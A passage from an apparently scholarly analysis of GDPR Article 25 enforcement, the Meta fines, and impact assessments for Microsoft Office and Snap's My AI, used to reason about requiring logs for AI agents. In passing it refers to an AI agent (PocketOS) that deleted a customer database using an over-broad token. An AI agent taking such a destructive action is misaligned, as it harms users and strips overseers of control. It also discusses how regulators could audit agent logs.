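Bygrave mainly complains that Article 25 is vague and complex. He writes that its language is like encryption to engineers without legal training. He also thought the vagueness would make it hard for authorities to impose stiff penalties, so compliance would depend more on other incentives, which are weak. For instance, a controller with good safeguards may not have to tell people about a data breach, and an authority considers such safeguards when it sets a fine. Few engineers would redesign a product for these reasons. Bygrave also doubted that controllers could create a market for privacy technology while powerful companies and governments depended on easy access to data.

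His prediction about penalties was too pessimistic. Michelakaki and Barros Vale studied decisions up to early 2023 and conclude that authorities are willing to enforce the article and that it is "capable of real bite". But frequent enforcement does not prove that the text is clear. Dewitte observes that authorities tend to add Article 25 to a list of other breaches without explaining what the controller did wrong at the design stage. An engineer who reads such a decision may learn that a system was unlawful without learning how to design a lawful one.

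There is less evidence on whether Article 25 has changed engineers' work. The UK authority audited 11 groups of schools that had agreed to take part. It found that 72% had not documented or explained their measures for minimising and pseudonymising data, and 54% had not built basic privacy checks into project and risk management. This fits Bygrave's prediction, but the sample is small, and school administrators are not software engineers.

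Waldman argued in 2020 that the text of Article 25 has no meaningful connection to Privacy by Design, whether judged by its words, their context, the drafters' purpose or earlier case law. He thought the best hope was for the EU's Court of Justice to interpret the article in light of the GDPR's broader aims. Dewitte agrees that the article does not faithfully reflect the literature on Privacy by Design but calls this "a feature, rather than a bug", because the legislators wrote their own concept and so avoided bringing years of controversy over an existing one into the law.

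Dewitte has the stronger legal argument, because a duty can work without matching the theory that inspired it. Waldman's point still matters when Article 25 is used as a precedent, because Cavoukian's principles may be sound even if the article achieves little, and a successful prosecution under it would not show that they work.

*The trouble with Article 25 (and how to fix it)* (Rubinstein and Good, 2020) raises the technical objection that the same text can lead either to procedural "business as usual" or to many new system architectures. Privacy engineers distinguish between "hard" privacy, in which cryptography keeps the company running a system from ever receiving the data, so users do not have to trust the company, and "soft" privacy, in which the company receives the data and offers tools such as consent forms and dashboards to help people make choices about it. Article 25 does not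 indicate which approach it requires, so a company can choose the cheaper one and claim to have complied.

The EDPB guidelines treat privacy-enhancing technologies as one possible means among many and do not specify any that would be sufficient, relying instead on the test of effectiveness. Some national authorities have gone further. Spain's has published practical examples, including encryption, data separation and access controls, and Catalonia's has written a guide for developers. Bygrave conceded that it was unreasonable to expect such detail from Article 25. He thought its real value might lie in making controllers think about privacy when they define what a system should do, and in starting a discussion between regulators and engineers.

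Dewitte argues for open wording because a law has to survive changes in technology. The Polish authority criticised the Warsaw University of Technology for protecting stored passwords with MD5, an old method of scrambling data, without further safeguards. Finland's authority found the same method outdated in school software. If a law from the 1990s had listed approved techniques, it might well have included MD5, and controllers could have kept using it lawfully long after attackers learned to defeat it.

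This is a good argument against listing techniques, but it does not rule out all specific duties. The logging rule for police databases, for example, specifies which operations to record but leaves the technology open, so it should become outdated more slowly than a list of software tools. Dewitte also acknowledges that an open standard depends on authorities with enough resources to issue guidance and cooperate with one another. Without such authorities, controllers have to work out for themselves what the standard requires.

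### Enforcement before harm or before processing

A design duty is meant to prevent harm, so an authority should be able to act before any occurs, but the authorities disagree about this. In a 2018 case, the Austrian authority refused to act on a complaint that weak safeguards in a public repository had exposed a man's data, because he could not show that anyone had improperly accessed them. The nurse in *I v. Finland* had also struggled to prove improper access. The Belgian authority was stricter with a medical laboratory that gave doctors access to test results through an unencrypted website. The laboratory said it had never detected an attack, but the authority still found a breach of Article 25 and fined it.

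In both cases the controller already held the data. A harder case is a badly designed system that a company has not yet used on the person who complains, or on anyone. The people who complained about the Belgian tax library had refused to log in with a Microsoft account, so the library had not processed their data in that way. The authority held that it could apply Article 25 even without any processing or breach of the basic principles in Article 5.

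Italy's authority took a similar view of Iliad, a telephone company that made new customers tick a box accepting its privacy policy, including the use of their data for marketing. Iliad did not use the data for marketing, but the authority found the design of the sign-up process unlawful. In its decision on children's Instagram accounts, the Irish authority reasoned that Article 25 covers "potential risks" and "possible harms" as well as harm that has already happened.

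Finland's authority issued only a warning to a housing company that asked its clients for health information, because the company had not yet collected any. It said that collecting the information would be unlawful. Austria's Supreme Court read paragraph 2 narrowly in a case against two car rental companies. It held that contract terms allowing unlawful processing could not in themselves breach a duty to take measures.

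Italy's authority found a breach and Finland's saw only a future one, but both went no further than a warning, so the practical difference is smaller than the legal one. For a company about to launch a product, whether an authority will order changes matters more than how it classifies the fault. A law on AI logs could avoid much of this dispute by stating that a developer breaks the law if it deploys a system without the required logs, even if nothing has gone wrong.

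### Russmedia and the EU's Court of Justice

Michelakaki and Barros Vale hoped in 2023 that the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) would decide whether Article 25 applies before any processing. The court has not needed to decide this, but in December 2025 it gave a far-reaching judgment on what companies must do in advance. According to the CJEU's press release on the case, *Data protection* (2025), an unknown person placed an advertisement on a Romanian online marketplace run by Russmedia on 1 August 2018. The advertisement falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services and included her photographs and telephone number. Russmedia removed it within an hour of her request, but other websites had already copied it.

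A Romanian court awarded her €7,000. A higher court then ruled for Russmedia, treating it as a mere host with no liability for what its users published. On a further appeal, the Romanian judges asked the EU court for guidance. It answered that Russmedia was a controller of the personal data in the advertisement, because the data reached the public only through its marketplace. Such a company must therefore take three steps before publication:

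1. identify advertisements that contain sensitive data, such as information about a person's sex life;
2. check whether the advertiser is the person the data describe;
3. if not, refuse the advertisement unless that person has explicitly consented or another exception in the GDPR applies.

The marketplace must also try to prevent other sites from unlawfully copying such advertisements. The CJEU added that the EU's liability exemption for hosts does not release a marketplace from these duties.

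An analysis on LexBlog traces the steps to the general articles on accountability, controllers' responsibility, data protection by design and security, and notes how quickly the court moved from these broad provisions to specific demands. The judgment therefore shows that Article 25, read together with the other articles, can lead to concrete instructions for the design of a service, which weakens the claim that it is too vague to mean anything. But the judgment does not show what Article 25 would require by itself.

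The judgment also narrows the gap between controllers and designers. The law firm Reed Smith explains that the court relied on how Russmedia "sets the parameters" of the processing through the way its platform works. A company that both designs and runs a service will find it harder to argue that only its users are responsible. But Russmedia operated the marketplace itself. A company that only sells marketplace software would still have a good argument that it is a producer, which the GDPR encourages but does not require to build in data protection.

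Lawyers disagree about how widely the ruling applies. Woods (2025) reports that some think it reshapes the obligations of online businesses across the EU, while others doubt that it applies to very different services. Bird & Bird's *CJEU’s Russmedia decision* questions whether small companies, and platforms with a very large number of advertisements, can carry out the checks. This objection is serious because a site that receives thousands of advertisements a day would have to automate the search for sensitive data and would inevitably make mistakes.

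The advertisement appeared about ten weeks after the GDPR began to apply. Marketplaces then waited more than seven years for the EU's highest court to rule on whether they had to check advertisers' identities. If an AI law left courts to decide what logs and explanations must contain, the first authoritative ruling would probably concern a model that its developer had retired years earlier.

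## Fines for bad design: the Meta decisions and the wider record

Ireland's Data Protection Commission has imposed the largest fines for breaches of Article 25 of the GDPR. Under the GDPR, it is the lead regulator across the EU for Meta, TikTok and several other large technology companies because their European headquarters are in Ireland. It must send draft decisions to its counterparts in other member states, which can object. In three cases decided between 2022 and 2024, it fined Meta a total of €921 million, of which €580 million was for design faults.

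### Instagram's public accounts for children

Instagram used to make new accounts public by default for users aged 13 to 17, which is close to a textbook breach of the default rule in Article 25(2). It also let these users open business accounts, which sometimes required or helped them to publish their phone numbers or email addresses, according to the Data Protection Commission's *Inquiry concerning the processing of personal data relating to child users*.

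The authority opened its inquiry on 21 September 2020. SCL's *Irish Data Protection Commission announces decision in Instagram inquiry* (2022) credits David Stier, an American data scientist, with the information that prompted it. The authority found other problems when it examined Instagram's sign-up process. Neither Stier nor the authority needed access to Meta's code, because the contact details were on public pages and anyone could sign up.

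Six other authorities objected to the draft decision, so the EDPB had to settle the dispute. The Irish authority issued its final decision on 2 September 2022. The fine of €405 million consisted of ten penalties. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that the largest part, €170 million, was for two breaches of the duty to give people clear information. Breaches of Article 25 accounted for €75 million, less than a fifth of the total.

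The authority also ordered Meta to take specific remedial steps. The right design is easy to describe for this flaw, since a child's account should start as private and a business account should work without a published phone number. Meta told the Irish broadcaster RTÉ that the inquiry had focused on "old settings that we updated over a year ago". Meta therefore seems to have changed Instagram during the inquiry, before any fine. This is better evidence that a design duty can change a product than a policy document would be, although Meta may have been responding to wider criticism about teenagers' safety.

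### Phone numbers and the scraping of Facebook

In April 2021, news media reported that a large collection of Facebook users' data had appeared online. The Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry on 14 April. According to its *Inquiry concerning Meta Dataset*, the inquiry covered Facebook's search function and the contact importers in Messenger and Instagram from 25 May 2018, when the GDPR began to apply, until September 2019.

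A contact importer compares the phone numbers in a user's address book with the numbers attached to accounts, so that the user can find friends. Anyone who uploads a long list of invented numbers can use the same tool to learn which numbers are real and whose they are. When software does this in bulk, it is called scraping. The scraper doesn't need to break in, because the tool is matching numbers to accounts as it was designed to. A safer design would limit how many numbers one account can check, or would hide people from searches by phone number unless they chose to be found.

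On 25 November 2022 the authority fined Meta €265 million, all of it for breaches of Article 25. The case is an exception to Dewitte's complaint that authorities merely add the article to a list of other breaches, because it was entirely about the design of the tools. But the inquiry began 19 months after the end of the period it examined. If the scrapers had not shared the data, the authority might never have looked at the contact importers.

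### A token that opened the whole profile

The third case concerned access tokens, the same kind of digital key that the PocketOS agent used to delete a database. Facebook introduced a new video upload tool in July 2017. Its existing "View As" feature showed users how their page looked to someone else. If a user opened the video tool from "View As" together with a birthday-greeting feature, Facebook generated a token for the other person's account. The token gave the user full access to that person's profile, and the user could repeat the process from that profile to reach more accounts.

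The Data Protection Commission (2024) reported that intruders automated these steps between 14 and 28 September 2018 and gained access to about 29 million accounts, some 3 million of them in the EU and the wider European Economic Area. Facebook's security staff noticed an abnormal rise in video uploads, removed the faulty function and told the authority on 28 September, 14 months after the flaw entered the product.

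The authority adopted its decisions on 12 December 2024. The Data Protection Commission's *Inquiries into Meta Platforms Ireland Limited (Token Breach)* divides the €251 million as follows:

- €130 million for breaking the general duty of protection by design;
- €110 million for breaking the default rule;
- €8 million for leaving information out of the breach notification;
- €3 million for failing to document the facts of the breach at the time.

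The authority faulted Meta under the general duty for not using "alternative and more appropriate measures". Its finding on the default rule is more useful to an engineer because it identifies the fault as "unnecessarily broad access". A token for uploading a video should have allowed only that. Railway's account-wide token had the same weakness eight years later. In both cases, a narrower token would have contained most of the damage, whatever the intruder or the agent was trying to do.

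Facebook built the video tool ten months before the GDPR applied, but that did not protect the company because the duty is ongoing.

| | Instagram accounts | Facebook scraping | Facebook tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design flaw | Children's profiles public by default; contact details published | Contact tools open to bulk searches | Token gave access to a whole profile |
| Dates of the flaw | Corrected more than a year before the decision, according to Meta | May 2018 to September 2019 (period examined) | July 2017 to September 2018 |
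| Inquiry opened | September 2020 | April 2021 | 2018 |
| Decision | September 2022 | November 2022 | December 2024 |
| Total fine | €405 million | €265 million | €251 million |
| Part for Article 25 | €75 million | €265 million | €240 million |
| Status in April 2026 | Appeal pending | Appeal pending | Appeal pending |

### Design cases across Europe

The Meta fines are unusually large, but authorities have applied Article 25 many times. In a study for the Future of Privacy Forum, a non-profit organisation, Michelakaki and Barros Vale found more than 150 decisions before March 2023 that mentioned the article. They analysed 92 cases in detail, including 82 decisions by authorities and 10 court rulings. They chose the cases they considered most important, so the proportions in their sample are weak evidence of how often authorities find a breach.

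Besides disagreeing about whether the article applies before any processing, some authorities were reluctant to find a breach if the incident was isolated, while others did not require a pattern. A design fault that has gone wrong only once could therefore be treated as unlawful in one country and as an accident in another.

Most authorities are reluctant to say what the controller should have built. This also weakens deterrence, because other companies learn little from a finding that appropriate measures were lacking. They can learn more from the three Meta cases, mainly because the faults were concrete. The Instagram decision, for example, can teach something to anyone who designs a sign-up page.

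Decisions against offenders do not show how many organisations comply. The UK authority's school audits are slightly better evidence, because the schools had volunteered and the auditors were not following up a leak. They found gaps in most of the 11 groups. If failures are that common among volunteers, many breaches of Article 25 probably never reach a regulator.

The Irish authority has continued to use Article 25 since the study ended. In September 2023 it fined TikTok €345 million, again over children's accounts that were public by default, and TikTok has appealed. In November 2024 it fined Sligo County Council €29,500 for breaches of Article 25 and other provisions. The council had been running surveillance cameras and number plate readers without adequate safeguards.

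The smaller case had the clearer result. The Data Protection Commission's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) records that the authority temporarily banned the council from using cameras at several sites and ordered a list of changes. Inspectors visited the control rooms in June 2025 and found a digital map of all the cameras, new signs and better security. By September the authority was satisfied that the council had complied. The order and inspection led to this result within ten months, while the fines against Meta and TikTok were still before the courts.

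Across all types of breach, CMS's *GDPR Enforcement Tracker Report* (2026) counts 2,685 fines totalling about €6.11 billion up to 1 March 2026. That is 440 more fines and €487.6 million more than a year earlier. The average fine of almost €2.3 million is misleading because Ireland's 35 fines make up about two thirds of the total. Without them, the average would be roughly €0.8 million.

### What a design fine costs Meta

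Article 83(4) of the GDPR caps fines for breaches of Article 25 at €10 million or 2% of a company's worldwide revenue in the previous year, whichever is higher. The cap is twice as high for breaches of the basic data protection principles. The legislators therefore treated bad design as a less serious offence, even though it can affect every user of a product at once.

The scraping fine is the easiest to compare with this cap because all of it was for breaches of Article 25. Meta's 2021 revenue was about $118 billion, or roughly €100 billion, so the cap was around €2 billion. Because the authority imposed only about 13% of that, a higher cap would not have raised the fine. The fine was 0.24% of Meta's 2022 revenue of about €111 billion, or some 21 hours of sales, and 1.2% of that year's profit of about €22 billion.

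Delay reduces the cost further. Suppose that in May 2018 Meta had foreseen this fine and expected to pay it eight years later. If the company could earn 5% a year on its money in the meantime, it would have needed to set aside only €179 million. And it could not have been sure of paying at all. A rational company would estimate the expected cost of a design fault as

*p × q × F ÷ (1 + r)^t*

where *F* is the fine, *p* the chance that a regulator discovers the fault, *q* the chance that the fine survives an appeal, *r* the yearly return on money and *t* the number of years before payment. Nobody has measured *p* or *q*. If one such fault in four comes to light and three fines in four survive, the expected cost of a €265 million fine falls to about €34 million, which Meta earned in less than three hours in 2022. If only one fault in 20 comes to light, it is under €7 million.

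These figures assume that a company can predict the fine. They leave out legal fees, bad publicity, the cost of changing the product, and what the company gains from the design. Public accounts and easy contact searches help a social network grow, so a fine deters a company from using them only if it exceeds the value of that growth. Doubling the fine raises the expected cost as much as doubling the chance of discovery, but the chance of discovery matters most because it may be close to zero for a fault that outsiders cannot see.

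### Four billion euros, mostly uncollected

By April 2026, Ireland had imposed fines of €4.04 billion under the GDPR and collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. The gap exists because a fine becomes payable only when a court confirms it, and an appeal suspends collection, according to *Fines*, the Data Protection Commission's public table of every decision. Organisations have paid 21 of the 35 fines in the table, but every fine above €17 million is under appeal.

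The organisations that paid were mostly small or public. They include the public health service, an elder care company, University College Dublin and Slane Credit Union, which paid €5,000. A single €17 million payment by Meta makes up about 85% of the money collected. The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission owed more than €4 billion in fines* (2026) put the uncollected amount at €4.02 billion.

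An appeal does not cancel a fine, so Meta may still have to pay all three. The courts have been slow to settle even the procedure. At the end of 2025, the Irish High Court had still not decided what kind of appeal a company may bring against a GDPR fine. It planned to decide this in a case brought by LinkedIn, and in October it refused to let Meta argue the same points in two of its own appeals. In another of Meta's cases, the High Court had adjourned the appeal until the EU's courts ruled on a separate dispute. The Court of Appeal reversed the adjournment in May 2025, holding that judges should pause such cases only where necessary to avoid injustice.

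An order to change a product can be a heavier penalty than a fine, and companies can delay orders as well as fines. In April 2025 the authority fined TikTok €530 million for transferring European users' data to China, and told it to stop the transfers if it could not make them lawful within six months. TikTok argued in court that obeying would mean moving thousands of staff and spending billions of dollars, which is several times the fine. The High Court suspended the order in November 2025, on condition that TikTok told its users more about the transfers, and the Supreme Court has agreed to hear the authority's appeal.

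Even a fine that is paid promptly may not deter later failures. Ireland's public health service paid a €65,000 fine that the Data Protection Commission imposed in 2020. In August 2026 the commission fined it another €645,000 because intruders had reached old medical files in disused psychiatric hospitals. The commission treated similar earlier failures with paper health records as an aggravating factor (Data Protection Commission, 2026). Fines against public bodies are a special case because the money moves from one part of the state to another. Similarly, Finland, rather than the hospital, paid for the missing access log.

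This record is weak evidence that sanctions deter the largest companies. The fines do penalize design choices, which is an important condition for deterrence, and Sligo's council and probably Instagram changed their practices. However, Instagram's changes came before the fine, and Sligo's followed an order and an inspection. Regulators seem to have more influence while examining a particular product than when punishing a company years later.

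### How a regulator would discover a missing log

The record is more encouraging about regulators' ability to recognise a breach. The Irish authority identified a specific fault in each of the three Meta products, and none of the other authorities objected to its draft decisions on the tokens. But something had already alerted the Irish authority to each fault. Stier could see children's phone numbers on public pages, journalists could see the scraped data, and the law required Meta to report the token breach.

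Inadequate logging by an AI developer leaves no comparable trace. The system works as usual, and no one's data appears on the internet. The defect shows only when someone asks for a record and the developer cannot produce it, as the Finnish nurse discovered four years after she first suspected her colleagues. Even then, the person asking needs some other reason to suspect the system did something wrong.

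An accident could supply that reason. After the PocketOS deletion, customers noticed the outage at once, and an investigator would naturally have asked for the agent's records. But a law that relied on accidents would miss agents whose mistakes are small or look like human error. Investigators would also discover a gap in the records too late to help with the accident that revealed it.

A company's own monitoring is another possible source. Facebook found the token attack because its staff were watching upload activity, and it then had to report the breach to the regulator. Relying on this for AI logs is circular, because a developer needs good records to detect an incident, and one with poor records may honestly report nothing.

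Meta's €17 million fine is a more promising model. The company had notified the authority of twelve data breaches in 2018, and the authority asked for evidence of its security measures. According to ComplexDiscovery's *A Fine Irish Day?*, Meta lacked measures to "readily demonstrate" how it protected users' data in practice. The inquiry also examined whether the security was adequate, but the violations it found were of the GDPR's duties to take responsibility for compliance and be able to prove it. A Meta spokesperson told ITPro (*Meta hit with €17 million fine over multiple GDPR breaches*) that the fine was about record-keeping, "not a failure to protect people's information".

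This was close to a fine for an inadequate log. The authority had to prove only that Meta could not show what security measures it had taken, not that weak security had harmed anyone. An AI law could similarly make it an offence to be unable to reconstruct a system's actions when a regulator asks. The regulator would still need a reason to ask, which in Meta's case was the series of breaches.

In the token decisions, the authority fined Meta €3 million for failing to document the breach and €240 million for the design faults. On those figures, a company that expected its records to prove a serious design fault would be better off not keeping them. In this case the authority established the fault anyway, because Facebook had found and reported it. With an AI agent, the log may be the only evidence of what happened, so the penalty for a missing log would have to be at least comparable to the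 penalty for the conduct the log could have revealed.

Regulators also depend on companies to tell them the truth. During the inquiry into its transfers to China, TikTok maintained that it stored no European users' data there and that staff in China only had remote access. In April 2025, just before the final decision, it told the authority that in February it had discovered some of the data on servers in China. The authority had to open a second inquiry, and inspected TikTok's offices that November. A regulator that could not establish for itself which country held the data would struggle even more to tell whether a developer's logs omitted some of an agent's actions.

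Regulators can avoid relying on complaints or leaks by carrying out their own inspections, as happened in Sligo. The case was one of a series of inquiries into surveillance by local councils, which the authority began on its own initiative in 2018. The breaches it found included one of section 82(2) of Ireland's Data Protection Act, part of the section that puts the EU's logging rule for police databases into Irish law. Officials discovered the fault because they went looking and had a specific rule to check against, but they did not reach a decision until 2024.

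An inspector of a frontier AI system could choose several sessions at random and ask the developer to reconstruct which tools the agent called, what data came back and who approved each step. To guard against selective records, the inspector could compare the answers with logs held by an independent party, such as the cloud company whose database the agent used. A developer would then face a real chance of discovery even if nothing had gone wrong. In the formula above, *p* would depend on how often inspectors came, which a legislator can influence, rather than on whether a leak occurred.

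Such a programme needs staff with time to carry it out. The Irish authority had 295 staff and a budget of €29 million in 2025, about a ninth of the scraping fine, and it does not keep the fines it collects. It received 16,160 new cases that year, 45% more than in 2024, and notes that many people now use AI to make their complaints, which makes the paperwork longer and more complex. The Irish Times' *How Ireland’s regulators are taking action against Big Tech* (2026) counted five large inquiries into the social network X alone, after the authority opened one that covers its AI system Grok. An authority with that workload will tend to investigate the harms people bring to it, which rarely include missing logs.

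## Impact assessments before launch: Microsoft Office and Snap's My AI

A regulator that waits for complaints will seldom hear about a missing log, but the GDPR also requires companies to look for faults themselves. Under Article 35, a controller must carry out an impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. Under Article 36, it must consult the regulator if it cannot reduce that risk. A law on AI logs could use the same procedure, requiring developers to assess before release whether an outsider could reconstruct what their system did.

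Impact assessments have a mixed record. An assessment that the Dutch government commissioned in 2018 led Microsoft to change Office for business customers around the world. Snap, which makes the messaging app Snapchat, wrote four assessments of its chatbot in 2023. The UK regulator provisionally found all four inadequate, while the chatbot stayed on the market.

### What Articles 35 and 36 require

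Under the article, the controller must first judge whether its plans are likely to create a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, particularly if they involve new technologies. An assessment is always required for automated evaluation of people that leads to legal or similarly serious decisions about them, for large-scale use of sensitive data or criminal records, and for large-scale monitoring of public places. National authorities publish lists of further cases.

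Article 35(7), which the ICO's *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) on Snap applies point by point, sets the minimum contents:

1. a systematic description of the processing and its purposes;
2. an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes;
3. an assessment of the risks to people;
4. the measures that the controller plans to take against those risks.

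This list does not require the controller to test the system. A controller that has a data protection officer must ask for that officer's advice. The officer also monitors the assessment, but the controller makes the final decision, even if it goes against the advice. The controller must review the assessment when the risks change.

When a controller consults the regulator under Article 36, the regulator has up to eight weeks, or 14 in complex cases, to give written advice, and it can use its ordinary powers, including a ban. Read literally, the article requires consultation whenever the risk would be high "in the absence of measures" to reduce it, which would cover almost every assessment. In Snap's case, the ICO instead looked at the risk that remained after the company's safeguards. On that reading, a controller that rates its own remaining risk as "medium" does not have to consult the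 regulator.

The GDPR imposes no general duty to publish assessments either. Outsiders usually learn what an assessment contains only if the controller publishes it or a regulator or court asks for it.

### Undisclosed logging in Microsoft Office

In 2018 the Dutch central government had about 300,000 computer workstations, in bodies such as the ministries, the police, the courts and the tax authority. SLM Rijk, an office in the Ministry of Justice and Security, negotiates with Microsoft for these bodies. It hired a consultancy, Privacy Company, to assess the telemetry in Office, which is the data the software automatically sends to Microsoft about how people use it.

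Privacy Company's *Impact assessment shows privacy risks Microsoft Office ProPlus Enterprise* (2018) calls the results alarming. Office regularly sent records of what individual employees did in Word, Excel, PowerPoint and Outlook to servers in the United States. Microsoft could learn, for example, that someone had pressed the backspace key several times in a row. If an employee looked up a word in the online spelling checker, Microsoft could also collect the sentences before and after it.

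Employees did not know about this, and administrators could not switch it off. Microsoft had published no documentation of the telemetry and had encoded the data stream, so the investigators could not read it directly and had to rely on Microsoft for the number of event types. Nas and Terra (2019) report in *DPIA Windows 10 Enterprise v.1809 and preview v. 1903* that Microsoft, at a meeting on 28 August 2018, put the number at 23,000 to 25,000 for Office, compared with 1,000 to 1,200 for Windows 10. Between 20 and 30 engineering teams worked with the Office data and could add new event types at any time.

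The risk the investigators found was therefore itself a form of logging. Microsoft kept the records for 30 days to 18 months, or longer if it thought this necessary, and used them for purposes ranging from security to product development. The records were detailed but were not an audit log, because they served Microsoft's engineers and outsiders could not inspect them. A law that told AI developers to log as much as possible, rather than listing a few events as the EU does for police databases, could produce something close to Office's telemetry, with the same danger to the people whose work it records.

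Privacy Company identified eight high risks, including the storage of sensitive information, for instance from email subject lines, and the lack of any tool to delete old data. The Next Web (2018) also lists insufficient control over Microsoft's subcontractors.

### What Microsoft changed

SLM Rijk reached an agreement with Microsoft on 26 October 2018, before publishing the assessment. The justice minister described the deal in a letter to the lower house of parliament (Tweede Kamer, *Brief van de minister van Justitie en Veiligheid*, 2018). Microsoft agreed to change its products so that the government could use them lawfully, and to deliver the changes for checking in April 2019. Until then, government bodies were to block the data streams with temporary settings that Microsoft had supplied. If the changes proved inadequate, SLM Rijk could ask the Dutch data protection authority for prior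 consultation under Article 36 and for enforcement.

Microsoft released the new version of Office on 29 April 2019. Administrators could now reduce telemetry to a minimum, and users could inspect the data that Office sent from their computers. In May, Microsoft published detailed documentation and signed new contract terms. According to Privacy Company's *New DPIA on Microsoft Office and Windows software* (2019), the new terms cut the permitted purposes for data processing from eight to three. They also banned Microsoft from using the data for profiling, market research or advertising unless the customer explicitly asked for it.

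The government checked Microsoft's changes. Nas and Terra describe the method used for Windows, which Privacy Company assessed at about the same time. A government IT supplier built a test laboratory and ran four scripted scenarios that imitated an ordinary employee's working day. It recorded all outgoing network traffic during each scenario and for three days afterwards, and saved copies of the test machines so that others could repeat the work. But the supplier needed Microsoft's own viewer to read the encoded telemetry. It could use the traffic recordings to find unexpected connections, but not to independently confirm what the viewer displayed.

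Microsoft had explained that its lowest setting, "Neither", would stop all diagnostic data about the use of the installed software. When Privacy Company tested the new version of Office, it found little difference between "Neither" and the next level up, which a reader of the documentation would have missed. Microsoft then said that it collected two other types of data regardless of the setting. The remaining data contained no text from files or emails, and Privacy Company concluded that the eight original risks were under control.

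In July 2019 the ministers reported the results to parliament in the Tweede Kamer's *Brief van de ministers van Justitie en Veiligheid* (2019). The product changes were available to business customers worldwide, but the contract terms, which included a yearly audit, covered only Dutch central government bodies that bought through SLM Rijk. PONT Data&Privacy's *Memo* (2019), a translation of SLM Rijk's account, adds that Microsoft had to open its systems, premises and documents to an independent auditor whom SLM Rijk would appoint. The Rijksoverheid's *Report on profiling restrictions Microsoft* (2021), a later assurance report, covers the limits on profiling from July to September 2020, which suggests that the government used its right to audit.

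### Why the Dutch government succeeded

Size was the most obvious reason. Microsoft faced one negotiator for 300,000 workplaces, instead of hundreds of public bodies that would each have made the same request. Most controllers are in the weaker position that Dewitte describes. Privacy Company advised other organisations to negotiate through an umbrella body, which implies it did not expect them to succeed alone.

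The threat of enforcement was also credible. In 2017 the Dutch authority had found that the telemetry in Windows 10 broke data protection law, and Microsoft had changed Windows in response. That investigation left Microsoft with a viewer for Windows, which it adapted for Office users in 2019. Both the threat and the existing tool make it hard to say how much the assessment would have achieved by itself.

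By July 2019, Microsoft had not extended the improvements the government had won to Office Online or the mobile apps, and Privacy Company found five high risks there. At least three of the iPhone apps sent data about employees' use to an American marketing company that specialised in predicting people's behaviour. SLM Rijk advised government bodies not to use these products for the time being.

The case is also limited evidence for assessment before launch, because most Dutch government organisations were already using the versions of Office that Privacy Company examined. The assessment came before new versions and new contract terms, but long after Microsoft's engineers had designed the telemetry. The customer commissioned it because the GDPR places the duty to assess on the controller, not on the product's maker. SLM Rijk has since applied the same approach to an AI assistant, Microsoft's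 Copilot, in *M365 Copilot DPIA en FRAIA* (2024), which also assesses the assistant's effects on fundamental rights.

### Five assessments of one chatbot

Snap's My AI is a chatbot inside Snapchat that uses a GPT model from OpenAI. Snap sends OpenAI each question together with some of the user's earlier messages, an indication of whether the user is under 18, and the user's city if they have shared it. When a question suggests that the user might buy something, Snap also passes it to Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement.

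According to the ICO's decision, Snap first considered a generative AI feature in January 2023. It dated its first impact assessment 24 February and launched My AI for paying subscribers three days later. A second version followed on 13 April, six days before all UK users gained access. Between 1 March and 18 April, about 35.5% of My AI's average daily users were aged 13 to 17.

The ICO met Snap on 20 April, the day after the full release, and later asked informally to see the assessment. Snap declined because the assessment was a "live document" that it was still updating. The ICO issued a formal demand on 19 May, and Snap produced two more versions, dated 19 and 26 May. At first it blacked out parts of the earlier versions.

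On 6 October 2023 the ICO sent Snap a preliminary enforcement notice. It provisionally found that Snap's assessments met none of the four content requirements. It proposed to stop Snap from using UK users' data for My AI until the company completed a proper assessment. A Snap spokesperson responded that My AI had been through "a robust legal and privacy review process" before its release, according to PYMNTS's *Snap Faces Potential Suspension of AI Chatbot in UK*.

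Snap submitted a fifth version on 22 November. The ICO's comparison shows unusually clearly how much one company's account of the same product can vary.

| | First four versions | Fifth version |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of data | Unclear on advertising and on how long Snap kept each type of data | Step-by-step account of what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did, with storage periods |
| Number of users | Not stated | Daily and monthly figures for the UK, the EU and the world |
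| Sensitive data | No clear description of what users might disclose | One of seven risks that Snap analysed separately |
| Risk ratings | Single words in a table, without reasons | Reasons for each rating, and alternatives that Snap had rejected |
| Protection for children | No specific measures in the first two versions | Age-appropriate answers, controls for parents and limits on homework help |

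The earlier versions also rated the remaining risk to users aged 13 to 17 as "high" and marked it as "accepted", which on its face obliged Snap to consult the ICO before launch. Snap explained that its staff had settled on "medium" at meetings between 22 and 24 February and that someone had written down the wrong word. A senior executive confirmed this in a signed statement. The ICO remarked that the error had been repeated four times in a process Snap called rigorous, but it accepted the explanation.

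My AI remained available throughout the case, which the ICO closed on 21 May 2024. The ICO found that the fifth version of the impact assessment met the requirements of Article 35 and that Snap had not broken Article 36, so it had no grounds to order anything.

### What the ICO checked

Snap changed some features after the preliminary notice. In December 2023 it revised the message users see when they first open My AI. The original message had told them not to share confidential or sensitive information, but Snap had moved this warning to a support page without giving a reason in its assessments. By February 2024, parents could also switch the chatbot off on their teenager's account. These changes were improvements, but they came ten months to a year after launch and followed the threat of an order.

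The ICO mostly checked whether Snap had considered each required subject, not whether its answers were right. For example, Snap had concluded that people would probably be "more tentative" about sharing personal information with a chatbot than with a search engine. The ICO did not decide whether this was reasonable, or whether Snap could lawfully keep most conversations until the user deleted them or closed the account. A lawyer quoted by Pinsent Masons warned that the decision was therefore not an unequivocal "all clear".

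Snap kept a daily log of problems with My AI's answers from April to June 2023. The ICO cited this log as evidence that the chatbot was handling information about users' ethnic origin and sexual orientation, which Snap's first four assessments had not clearly described. The ICO could thus use a record made after launch to show a gap in an assessment written before it, so a law that required good logs would also make it easier to check developers' predictions.

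The ICO (2024) described its investigation as "a warning shot for industry" and promised to keep monitoring companies' risk assessments. But Snap launched with an inadequate assessment, completed a satisfactory one almost nine months later, and paid no fine. Another developer could reasonably conclude from this that it has little reason to delay a launch when a competitor is about to release a similar product.

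### Courts and researchers on the quality of assessments

English judges have examined an impact assessment more deeply than the ICO did in Snap's case. South Wales Police used cameras to scan faces in public places and compare them with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged this in court. The force had to prepare an impact assessment under a section of the Data Protection Act 2018 that repeats Article 35 for the police. The High Court accepted the assessment in 2019, asking only whether the force had exercised "reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". The ICO later quoted this test in its Snap decision.

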